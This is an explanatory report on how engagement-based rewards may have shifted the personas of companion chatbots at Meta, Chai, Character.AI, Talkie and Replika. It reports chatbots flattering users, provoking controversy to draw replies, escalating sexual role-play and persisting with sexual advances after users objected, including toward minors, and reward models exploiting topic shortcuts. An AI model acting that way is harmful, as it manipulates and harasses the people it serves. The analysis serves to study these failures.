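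Even before the launch, there were signs that the scores exaggerated progress. The reward model scored V4's replies above V3's 57.4% of the time, but human evaluators preferred them only 50.2% of the time. The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the reply that annotators preferred in October's interactive chats 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. A model retrained with the October data did so 64.4% of the time. Meta therefore had to keep retraining the reward model on conversations with its latest chatbots. Gauthier and colleagues found that errors can reinforce themselves in this arrangement.

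Meta noticed the problem with V12 because engagement fell. If a version had held people's attention through flattery or unwanted romance, the live test, like OpenAI's A/B tests, would have counted it as an improvement. The win-rate limit might not have stopped such a version, because it restricts how much scores rise in one release, regardless of why they rise. Many small changes in the same direction can each stay under 65%.

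### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues judged predicted user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They cite the V12 failure as one reason, which suggests that V12 may have used the predictions this way, but they don't say so. Their other reasons are four biases they found in the signals.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users upvote final answers, not clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict thumbs scores long answers higher than useful questions. A character trained on those scores would learn to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

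Thumbs-up here were also biased toward conversation endings, much as hearts were at Meta AI. Nie and colleagues compare this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy, although a chatbot that says good night isn't endorsing anything false.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore seem fairly accurate at predicting votes from the topic alone, without judging the quality of the reply. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of votes in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation are positive, and that both uses receive the same number of votes. A model using only the topic would rank a random upvoted reply above a random downvoted one 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

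This shortcut could push a persona toward romance because a reply can change the topic. In the invented example, a flirtatious answer to a question about cooking would make the conversation look more like romantic role-play, which would raise the answer's predicted approval. That would give it an advantage, because the reinforcement learning method Meta later adopted compares replies to the same message. A bonus given equally to all those replies would do no harm. Nie and colleagues don't publish the real ratios or say which use had the higher one, so it is unknown whether the shortcut had this effect.

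The last bias comes from earlier turns. If the user has been cheerful for ten messages, a thumbs-up is likely whatever the character writes next, and the reward models relied too much on that mood instead of the latest reply. Such a reward model gives weak guidance about what to write, and it may score a poor reply highly because the user liked earlier ones.

Using these predictions only for rejection sampling weakens their influence but doesn't remove it, because they still help decide which replies the next version imitates. The main reward also favors engaging replies, since annotators were asked which reply was more engaging, and such replies aren't necessarily accurate or good for the user. However, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators may be less receptive to flattery than users are.

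### How emojis spread without a reward

Some unwanted habits came from the conversations used in training. During reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

They attribute the rise to context carry-over from the real conversations the model was continuing. This effect ordinarily ends with the conversation, but here it seems to have persisted in the model after training, because the model was updated on replies that imitated the earlier turns.

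This is the most direct evidence in the Meta work that carried-over style can outlast a conversation, but the reward model may instead have favored bubbly wording, and a model that writes more bubbly sentences will probably add more emojis to them. Separating the two explanations would have required a second run with the emojis removed from the earlier turns as well. Meta's experience with stock phrases gives the carry-over explanation some support. The characters overused expressions such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and after Meta removed these from both the example replies and the conversations used for reinforcement learning, repetitive phrases became 60% less common in live chats.

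If the same thing happens with flirting, removing romance from the reward would not be enough. A model trained to continue many conversations in which users had relied on rerolls to steer toward flirting could become more flirtatious even if flirting did not increase its reward. Nie and colleagues tested only emojis, which are easy to count and can be removed from a transcript more cleanly than a flirtatious tone can.

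### Romantic conversations in the training data

A developer can also shift a persona by choosing which conversations to train on. Reinforcement learning is most useful where the model does badly, so developers often pick the conversations whose replies get the lowest average scores. When Nie and colleagues tried this, role-play and romantic conversations were four times as common in the training sample as in all traffic.

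The selection skewed toward romance unintentionally, because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations, whatever their quality. To fix this, Meta had the model write several replies to each message and chose the messages for which the scores varied most. Wide variation means that the model can reply either well or badly, so it has something to learn. The team presents this method as a replacement for selecting by low scores, but its description of the training still lists low scores as one of two grounds for selection. Meta may therefore have trained some versions on the skewed mix.

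Extra training on romantic conversations doesn't by itself make a chatbot more sexual. It could teach the chatbot to handle them tactfully, or to stay in character without raising the intensity. But the chatbot was rewarded for being engaging, and some users of a romantic character will find more intense replies more engaging.

### Whether the characters drifted

The characters became better at following their instructions, which is the best evidence against harmful drift. Staff and outside specialists chatted with them and mildly challenged them to break character, and a language model judged the replies. The share of replies that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. Violations included the wrong tone, lost personality traits and refusals to discuss appropriate topics. Nie and colleagues conclude that optimizing for engagement need not conflict with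 keeping a character stable, and they seem to be right for these versions.

However, V8 came out only three weeks after the public launch, so this improvement is weak evidence about the effect of months of training on public traffic. On a broader set of tests that continued to V15, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16%. The measure also can't distinguish a healthy persona from an unhealthy one. A character counts as following its instructions if its creator made it possessive and it acts possessively, or if its creator made it agreeable and it agrees with a delusion.

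Other measures changed in ways most users would welcome. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8. Unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell by more than half between V9 and V15, and lecturing became less common. Increasing sycophancy could produce the same figures, since it would also make a chatbot more positive and less inclined to object. Ruling that out would require checking whether the characters still disagreed when they should.

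Nie and colleagues publish no such check, and they give no figures for sexual content, uninvited romantic replies or safety violations in general. Their results can't show whether 15 rounds of optimizing for engagement made the characters more sycophantic or more sexual. Meta compared chosen and rejected replies for length, formatting and emojis so that training wouldn't amplify such habits unnoticed. It could do the same for flattery or declarations of love if it could detect them reliably, but it doesn't list either among the features it compared.

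### What the safety rules allowed

The main protection against sexual content was a separate safety layer. Automatic classifiers screened new characters, blocked unsafe messages and replies during chats, and filtered the conversations used for training. New versions also had to pass tests in which people tried to provoke bad behavior. Such a layer can stop only what the company's rules define as unsafe.

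In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the stories, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman said company policy prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged enforcement had been inconsistent.

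Meta removed the passages months after releasing V15. If its classifiers applied the document's rules while Meta was developing the 15 versions, romantic conversations with teenagers could have passed the filter and entered the training data. Nie and colleagues don't say whether they excluded minors' conversations. The rules still allowed romantic role-play with adults after the change, so they did not require the safety layer to remove it or prevent a gradual increase.

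The reporting also suggests that Meta's leadership wanted looser limits. Two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained to product managers that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Where the company permits romance and wants fewer restrictions, a character may become more romantic because of a product decision as much as user feedback. Neither Reuters nor Nie and colleagues separate these two causes.

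Meta has since tightened its rules for teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports that the new limits cover romantic content as well as self-harm. The rules for adults are looser. In *No One Is Like This*, Cole (2026) describes how an adult performer tested Muse, Meta's newer personal agent, by posing as one of her own fans. Muse at first refused to play her as someone who never says no, then agreed to play a "fictional" character indistinguishable from her and escalated each sexual advance. Muse is a different product from the character chatbots, and the test involved no votes or retraining, but it shows that Meta's current safeguards can allow considerable sexual escalation when an adult steers the conversation that way.

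## Conversation length, rerolls and retention as rewards at Chai

Meta kept its predictions of whether a user would write again out of reinforcement learning, but Chai built its chatbot around such predictions. Chai is an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described a reward for these characters based on records of what users do next, without any need for votes. They tested it on GPT-J, a language model that is long obsolete, but Chai was still using the same basic method in 2025.

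### How Chai turned behavior into a reward

To train the reward model, Irvine and colleagues automatically labeled replies from 50 million partial conversations as engaging or unengaging. One method counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so with K = 1 only the last reply in a conversation was unengaging. Setting K to 2 worked better. Another method counted a reply as unengaging if the user rerolled it and engaging otherwise. Chai asked users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars, and the researchers tried those ratings as labels too.

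A small language model, GPT-2, then learned to estimate the probability that a reply would pass, given the end of the conversation. For each user message, the app displayed whichever of four drafts this reward model scored highest, a method called rejection sampling. This limits how far the persona can shift, because choosing among four drafts can make a kind of reply at most four times as common as it is among the drafts. But Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, which would remove that limit.

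### Longer conversations and returning users

The study's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, from tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users. But the largest increase in conversation length in the detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. The best result for Chai's own version is 51%. The retention figure comes from a separate 30-day test of three reward models, and the version that achieved it lengthened conversations by only 17%.

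| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rerolls | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't reroll | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| The user continues and doesn't reroll | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Each figure is relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model, and the retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Irvine and colleagues don't report what share of that group was still active on day 30, but if it were 10%, a 30.3% increase would bring the share to about 13%.

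The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The model trained to predict rerolls hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much, so conversation length is a poor guide to whether people will return. It is unclear why the reroll signal worked better, since rerolls fell by about 8% in all three groups. Some replies may keep people talking by annoying them, and users may reroll some of those replies instead of arguing.

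Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9–10%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than earning top ratings. Each tenfold increase in the number of labeled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, which gives a company a reason to record as much user behavior as it can.

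Irvine and colleagues report nothing about what the characters said. They did not measure sexual content, flattery, hostility or users' distress, or ask users whether they were glad to have stayed. They also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the average, because a few very long ones made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Excluding the long conversations makes statistical sense, but they are where escalation has the most room to develop. The manuscript is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results.

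### Choosing replies for joy or for any response

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, did examine content, and their experiment comes closest to testing whether the choice of signal decides in which direction a persona drifts. They used the public's conversations with BlenderBot, a Meta research chatbot, including 3.1 million of its messages from August 2022 to January 2023.

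Their method resembled Chai's. They labeled each BlenderBot message by what the user did next, trained a classifier to predict that label, and used it to pick the best of 20 candidate replies. In one version, a message counted as good if the user replied at all, which is Chai's continuation label with K = 1. In others, the user's next message had to be long, or had to contain at least five words and sound positive or joyful.

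A language model then checked 200 replies from each version for undesirable traits, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Separately, crowdworkers compared the new replies with BlenderBot's originals. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
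|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A positive reply | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| A joyful reply | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing messages likely to get any reply made controversial messages more common, while choosing those likely to get a joyful reply made them half as common. Pang and colleagues suspect that the messages chosen to get any reply provoked people into answering one more time. Crowdworkers liked these messages no better than the originals.

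Out of 200 messages per version, the number of controversial ones rose from 34 to 49 when any user reply was rewarded. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the reward had no effect. The gap between 49 when any reply was rewarded and 17 when only joyful replies were is far too large to attribute to chance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of signal matters, but weaker evidence that rewarding any reply makes a chatbot worse.

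None of these versions optimized the length of the whole conversation. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would write, but their classifier was right less than 60% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, and they abandoned the idea. They use "optimizing for conversation length" to mean looking one message ahead. In most tests, Chai based its labels on only the next one or two messages.

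Rewarding joy risks encouraging flattery, which also makes people happy. The experiment didn't measure sycophancy or sexual content. Insincerity was slightly more common when the classifier chose for joy (22.5%) than in the original (20%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Pang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice. Because they tested single replies without releasing the new versions, they couldn't see how users would react over time.

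### Chai since 2023

In an early 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said the app had 1.4 million daily users, who spoke to it for 90 minutes on average. By then, the app drafted 16 replies to each message instead of four. Beauchamp described ranking them with a simple reward model that predicts whether the user will respond. More drafts allow a larger shift in persona. If 5% of drafts are escalating and the reward model always ranks them highest, users see an escalating reply 18.5% of the time with four drafts and 56% with 16.

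*Blurring Reality*, an MLST podcast episode from May 2025, discussed how a chatbot trained for engagement starts ending every message with a question. BlenderBot also asked for information more often under every signal in the table, whereas the versions of Meta AI trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. A chatbot may ask more or fewer questions depending on whether the reward is another message or a fond goodbye. According to one summary of the episode, Chai's reward drew on rerolls, edits and deleted messages. Chai paid for the episode, and MLST disclosed that some discussion of negatives was cut.

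Chai had also sped up its testing by showing users pairs of replies from different models and asking which was better, instead of waiting 30 days to measure retention. It could rank a new model from about 5,000 comparisons in about three hours, which let it test 20 to 50 models a day. But these choices reflect only how users feel at that moment, while a month gives them at least some time to tire of a character or regret the hours they spend with it.

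Beauchamp told Latent Space that users' preferences correlate with content that isn't family-friendly, and that he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to swear. He described this as a problem for measuring real improvement, and said Chai had used a safety test to deal with it but no longer needed the test after about a month. He also recalled noticing early on that people loved getting compliments from the AI. These remarks suggest that users' preferences favor crudeness and flattery, but they are one executive's impressions, and he gave no figures for sexual content.

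The interviewers asked whether Chai ranked models separately for people who wanted therapy, role-play or adult content. Beauchamp replied that people's tastes are similar enough for a single ranking to work very well. If Chai uses a single ranking, the choices of people who want adult content help determine which model people who want therapy get.

By July 2026 Chai's revenue exceeded $100 million a year, according to the company press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026). Apple was reviewing the app at the time, and Beauchamp called the latest version Chai's safest yet. The release describes a new safety system and staff who try to bypass it, but it includes no measurements and no information on whether the company had changed its engagement reward.

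### Character.AI and Talkie

Character.AI, a larger competitor, has disclosed less about its training. According to Blockchain News, its Kaiju models go through reinforcement learning based on user feedback before release. *Character Training at Scale*, one outsider's notes on *Character.AI*, lists star ratings and edited messages as the learning signals and calls the company's technical disclosure minimal. The role of rerolls, which users of such apps often call swipes, is unclear. ConductAtlas' *AI/ML Model Training Using User Data* reads the privacy policy as allowing the company to train on chats and behavioral data, but the policy doesn't show how the company actually uses them.

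Engagement influenced at least one technical decision at Character.AI. ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports that the company adopted a different internal design for its models after finding that the change didn't hurt engagement much. This shows that the company measured engagement when it compared models, but not that it used engagement as a training reward.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged technology companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies. The next month, Kentucky sued Character.AI for allegedly preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind brought by a state. Also in January, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several suits by families whose children had died by suicide. Because a complaint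 contains allegations and a settlement usually leaves disputed facts undecided, neither the Kentucky suit nor the settlements establish that Character.AI trained its models to maximize engagement, or that such training made the characters more sexual. Training records or sworn testimony could establish these claims.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, who made up about 10% of its 20 million users according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If the company trains on user feedback, the ban should keep most teenagers' reactions out of future training data, but it wouldn't undo their influence on existing models.

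The Chinese company MiniMax has published more about Talkie, its own character app. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, MiniMax disagrees with Beauchamp about averaging and warns that training a model to satisfy the average user would destroy the quirks that keep people loyal to niche characters. At one point, it found that "Domineering CEOs" were overrepresented in the character descriptions it used to generate training conversations. This would have made the model more aggressive with everyone, so MiniMax sampled character types more evenly. Its automatic tests do favor continued conversation, since they penalize replies that give the user no opening to respond.

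MiniMax's accounts differ on whose feedback it uses. According to the shorter one, MiniMax trains on signals such as rerolls and the time users spend, and time spent predicts satisfaction better than message count. According to the longer one, the feedback comes from "data specialists". Ordinary users' rerolls may therefore reach the model directly, only after specialists have filtered them, or not at all. MiniMax stops training early when replies start to lose variety, which limits one kind of drift.

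In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide, citing sexual content. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that the removal followed an investigation in which parents in Australia and the United States described characters having sexual and abusive conversations with their children. Company documents reportedly showed that people spent more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart. It is unclear whether training on user behavior caused the sexual content, which could also have come from the characters' creators or weak filters.

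### What a reroll can mean

Chai treats a reroll as a sign that the reply was bad, but a user may reroll a good reply because it wasn't intense enough.

MiniMax found that rerolls on Talkie cluster at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love, where users try several versions looking for the "perfect moment". It concluded that a reroll isn't a simple pass-or-fail verdict. If users on Chai behave the same way, Chai's labels would mark many confessions as failures even though users only wanted a better one. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to score confessions low, which would make characters more reserved. If the developer instead trained on pairs of discarded and kept replies, and users tended to keep the more passionate version, the same rerolls would make characters more passionate.

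Users who want intense replies can also produce a disproportionate share of the data. Suppose that 100 users each reroll a mild reply. Ninety of them were bored or had noticed a mistake, and they accept the next reply. The other ten want escalation and keep rerolling until they get it. If 5% of new replies are escalating, those ten users discard an average of 20 mild replies each, or 200 in total, while the other 90 users discard one each. A tenth of the users therefore account for more than two-thirds of the rejected replies. Of the 100 replies that users keep, an average of 14.5 are escalating, nearly three times the chatbot's usual rate. A developer who sees only the totals could wrongly conclude that users in general want escalation.

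Developers can sometimes use other information to work out why a user rerolled. A classifier can detect a refusal, and some errors are easy to check against the conversation. An edit is more informative than a reroll because it shows what the user wanted instead. Boredom and a desire for intensity are much harder to separate, since a more intense reply can satisfy both. The man with the companion app rerolled polite replies until the character flirted with him. Another user might have left an identical transcript and identical clicks, but rerolled the polite replies because they were repetitive and kept the flirtatious one because it was the first to offer something new.

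## Replika's votes and its unwanted sexual advances

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017 as a supportive friend. Replika is the main public case of a chatbot that made unwanted sexual advances, and Luka has acknowledged training it on users' votes. The votes may well have made the advances more common, but nobody has published a measurement of their effect, and complaints were at their worst around the time Luka introduced erotic pictures.

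### How Luka used the votes

Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or flag it as meaningless or offensive. In a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), the Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko described how Luka trained on the votes. Replika had been generating replies with GPT-3, which OpenAI ran as a paid service. Luka wanted its own model to avoid the cost, experiment freely and be free of OpenAI's terms of use. Its engineers trained GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on Twitter conversations and then on the GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. They aimed for a higher share of upvotes, and Fedorenko reported that the resulting model outperformed GPT-3.

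This was pooled training, similar to the repeated imitation of kept replies in the escalation example. Only upvoted replies entered the training set, so downvoting a reply had the same effect on that set as ignoring it. Downvotes lowered a model's share of upvotes when Luka compared models, but the training set gave the model no examples of what to avoid.

A minority of users could therefore have changed the chatbot for everyone. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast from early 2023, Luka's founder estimated that perhaps 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. The other numbers in this example are invented, and Luka has not published upvote rates for romantic messages. Suppose that 5% of replies are flirtatious, and that the 40% upvote a tenth of the flirtatious replies they get while other users upvote none. Everyone upvotes 2%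 of ordinary replies. Out of 10,000 replies, users then upvote 20 flirtatious ones and 190 ordinary ones, so flirtation makes up 9.5% of the training set. If the model can't distinguish the two groups of users, it will flirt nearly twice as often with everyone, even if the other 60% downvote every flirtatious reply.

Replika's model generated up to ten candidate replies to each message. Fedorenko's slides don't show how the app chose among them. If Luka favored replies that resembled upvoted ones, this selection would have added to the effect of training.

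Luka described its other controls in *Creating a safe Replika experience*, a blog post written after ChatGPT's release. Classifiers labeled every message as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. The app used these labels, along with the user's relationship to the chatbot, to produce a suitable reply. Users could choose a relationship such as friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner, and some of these options cost money. Those settings and the conversation were specific to each user, but neither Fedorenko nor the blog post describes a model or score trained on one person's votes. A downvote therefore probably went into a shared dataset and didn't directly correct that user's own companion.

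The Replika team acknowledged that upvotes can teach the model to agree too much, because users upvote replies that agree with them. They didn't discuss whether upvotes had made the model more romantic. They planned to add a reroll button, partly to collect more training data. They also planned a score called Relationship Bond, which would reward users for treating the chatbot kindly and help guide later training.

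### What users complained about

*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) studied English reviews of Replika in the US Google Play Store from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, the researchers used software to select 35,105 negative ones. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment. The researchers read the flagged reviews, rejected 240 and analyzed the remaining 800, which were 2.3% of the negative reviews.

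| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent inappropriate behavior, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| The chatbot sent or requested unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic messages led to a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| The conversation became sexual very early | 79 | 9.9% |
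| Role-play made the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

A review could count in more than one row. Some users said the chatbot kept pursuing a relationship no matter how often they downvoted it. One had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Another had asked for a friend and received "romantic selfies" when upset about a boyfriend. Even people who had paid for a romantic partner complained that Replika was more sexual than they wanted. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

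These reviews show that the controls sometimes failed, but not how often. People whose downvotes worked had little reason to write a harassment complaint, and Namvarpour and colleagues kept only negative reviews. They also grouped failed downvotes with failed stop commands and settings, so the number of people who complained about downvotes alone is unknown. An anonymous commenter on Product Hunt said that the chatbot improved after a thumbs-down on bad replies, but that is weak evidence too, since replies vary and the improvement may have had nothing to do with voting.

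The total of 800 probably misses some cases. The researchers checked the reviews that the language model flagged but left most of the others unchecked, and they had already removed the longest reviews, which might have been the most informative. But people are more likely to post after a bad experience, and press coverage may have encouraged more complaints. The reviews also contain little information about the writer's age, gender or earlier messages, so they can't be used to determine whether a user had once welcomed flirting and later changed their mind.

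### Harm that Replika started or joined

Screenshots of conversations give more of that context. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted to Replika's main Reddit forum between 2017 and March 2023. The researchers hand-coded 2,000 excerpts and had GPT-4o label the rest. About 29% contained harmful behavior by the chatbot. Sexual misconduct was the largest category apart from false information, with 1,678 cases (16.3% of the harmful excerpts and 4.7% of all excerpts). It included advances that users had clearly rejected, sexual conversations involving minors, and replies that trivialized or encouraged unethical sexual practices.

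These percentages describe what people chose to post, which was often a shocking or funny moment. The automatic labels may also overcount harm, since people who coded a random sample of 2,000 found only 22.7% harmful.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the chatbot's part in harm by who started it and how directly the chatbot took part:

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
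|---|---|---|
| Chatbot starts it | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| User starts it | Facilitator | Enabler |

The chatbot is a perpetrator when it makes an unprompted sexual advance, and an instigator when it brings up drug use and makes it sound appealing. It is a facilitator when it joins in a user's role-play about drugs. It is an enabler when it approves of something dangerous, as when Replika replied "LETS DO IT!!!" to a user who wrote about jumping off a tall building.

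Training on upvotes most easily explains the facilitator and enabler cases, because a model that has learned to agree will go along with what the user brings up. It could explain unprompted advances only if the model had learned that flirtation wins approval regardless of who is writing. Counts of the four roles would help show which pattern was more common, but Zhang and colleagues don't give them. They report that some users blamed other people's feedback, saying "toxic users" had trained "toxicbots".

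### Why downvotes might have failed

If Replika had learned mainly from each person's own votes, repeated downvotes should have made it flirt less with that person. The complaints therefore count against the simple explanation that users trained their own companions to be sexual. They fit pooled training, where one person's downvotes have almost no influence, and they fit Luka's upvote-only method even better. But they would also fit advances that came from a script or a sales feature, which votes might not affect.

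A downvote may also have had little effect within the conversation. Replika didn't yet have a reroll button, so a downvoted advance presumably stayed in the conversation and could influence the next reply.

Replika may have ignored some refusals because its model could see so little of the conversation. Fedorenko said that Luka limited the model's input to 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, to make it fast enough. A sentence such as "I only want a friend" could drop out of the input a few messages later, unless another part of the app put it back. One reviewer complained that the chatbot tried to "speak dirty" on the second day, after the reviewer had mentioned having a boyfriend and wanting only friendship. The limit can't explain why a chatbot would continue straight after the word "stop". It also makes a slow build-up through context carry-over less likely in the 2021 system, though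 Luka may have raised the limit in later versions.

### Data, filters and the sale of sexual content

Complaints about sexual behavior go back to Replika's release in 2017. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that scripts and prewritten replies made up about 90% of the product at the time, and generated text made up the rest. The earliest complaints predate the training on upvoted GPT-3 replies that Fedorenko described. Votes might have influenced the ranking of prewritten replies then, but no source shows that they did.

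The share of reviews with such complaints increased after Luka began generating replies with GPT-2 in March 2020 and GPT-3 that June. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the later switch to an in-house model with fewer constraints contributed further. The switch gave Replika a model trained on Twitter conversations and upvoted replies, and removed whatever limits OpenAI's terms had imposed. A model can learn to flirt from public conversations without anyone upvoting flirtatious replies, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the votes, the Twitter data or the loss of those limits contributed to the complaints.

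Replika already had a reputation before it offered erotic pictures. In March 2022, Fortune published an article about it titled *I downloaded an infamously creepy A.I. bot app* (Taylor, 2022). But the largest increase in complaints came around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began to send selfies. At first, erotic selfies were available only from female avatars. Male avatars began sending them in December, when complaints peaked at 2.97% of that month's reviews. Namvarpour and colleagues give the year of the peak as 2023, but their data end in October 2023 and their timeline shows the peak in December 2022.

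Many of the complaints described a sales technique in which the chatbot sent a blurred sexual picture after a little conversation and the app offered a subscription to reveal it. One user received such an offer at the seventh message, from a chatbot that claimed to have missed them. Training on votes might make a language model more likely to write "I missed you", but someone at Luka had to design the blurred image and payment screen. Advances this early also can't result from months of feedback from that user.

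Kuyda, however, told The Cognitive Revolution that Luka had never built features for sexual use or promoted the app that way, and that users had discovered what unfiltered models could do. But erotic role-play was one of the app's most popular features and, according to Zhang and colleagues, was originally available only to paying adults. Namvarpour and colleagues found advertisements from summer 2024, more than a year after the interview, that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

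The safety filters must have been too weak, because a working filter would have stopped unwanted advances whatever their origin. Luka's classifiers labeled romantic messages separately from unsafe ones, which made sense for an app that offered romance. But the same romantic message could be acceptable for one user and harassment for another. The app could distinguish these cases only by using the relationship setting and the conversation, and users reported that it ignored both.

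The sales explanation best fits the timing and the blurred pictures, but pooled votes could better explain why ordinary conversation became flirtatious with people who had chosen friendship. The two could also reinforce each other, since selling romance attracts users who upvote it, and training on their upvotes makes the shared model more romantic. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users were young men, a group more likely to start offensive conversations with chatbots, and warn that optimizing for their feedback could serve other people badly.

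The interviewer asked Kuyda whether data from users who wanted sexual conversations had changed how the chatbot behaved with others. She neither confirmed nor denied it, answering that one app can't serve too many purposes. Luka could have tested this by training two models that differed only in whether their data included the upvoted romantic replies, then counting how often each made advances to simulated users in the friend setting.

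### The removal of erotic role-play

Luka restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, but accounts of the reason differ. Zhang and colleagues attribute the restriction to users' outrage at the advances, while Namvarpour and colleagues attribute it to hostile press coverage and action by the Italian data protection authority. Kuyda said shortly afterwards that nobody had pressured Luka. She said that generated text had become too large a part of the product to control safely, and that she wanted to keep conversations at a "PG-13" level.

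Complaints of harassment fell significantly after the change, though some unhappy users may have left. The drop suggests that Luka could reduce the advances without waiting for users to vote them down. It doesn't show what caused them, because a filter blocks a sexual message whether the model learned it from Twitter or from upvotes.

The restriction also affected people who had chosen romance. Kuyda said Luka first tried to block sexual conversations around 2018, then relented after hearing from users with disabilities, people who had lost partners and others who weren't ready for intimacy with another person. This time, some users said the companion they loved was no longer the same. Kuyda had expected anger, since even removing the option to choose a profile picture had once brought many one-star reviews. She also acknowledged that revenue had fallen slightly. A month later, Luka restored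 erotic role-play for selected users.

The removal wasn't persona drift as defined so far, because the developer intended it. But an attached user may have experienced it in much the same way, as a familiar character changing overnight for reasons unrelated to anything the user had done. Attachment could also involve more than romance. In Roll to Disbelieve's *Strange course changes in Replika have users upset and confused*, a blogger recalls thinking of the conversations as creating a version of the writer that might survive after death.

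Much of this harm came from applying one rule to everyone. If the friend and partner settings had worked, Luka could have kept conversations platonic for users who chose friendship and left consenting adults' conversations alone. Because the settings were unreliable, it had to choose between continued harassment of some users and a sudden loss for others. Restoring the feature for selected users eased the loss, but by then people had seen how easily the company could change their companions.

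### The Italian proceedings and Replika in 2026

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country, citing specific risks to children. Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports that the authority later found no system for verifying users' ages. Luka had described an "age gate" in a blog post. It asked users to confirm their age and blocked those who said they were under 18, so a child could pass such a check by giving a false age.

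On April 10, 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* explains that Luka had failed to properly identify a legal basis for its various uses of personal data, including developing its language model. The decision also included a compliance order, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *AI*.

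These findings concern privacy and age checks, so they don't establish that votes caused the advances. Garante privacy's *AI*, the press release on the fine, also announced a more relevant investigation, into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. If it examines the reactions that went into the training data, it could answer the question that Kuyda did not. Luka had challenged the fine in court, and the case was still pending when the authority published the release.

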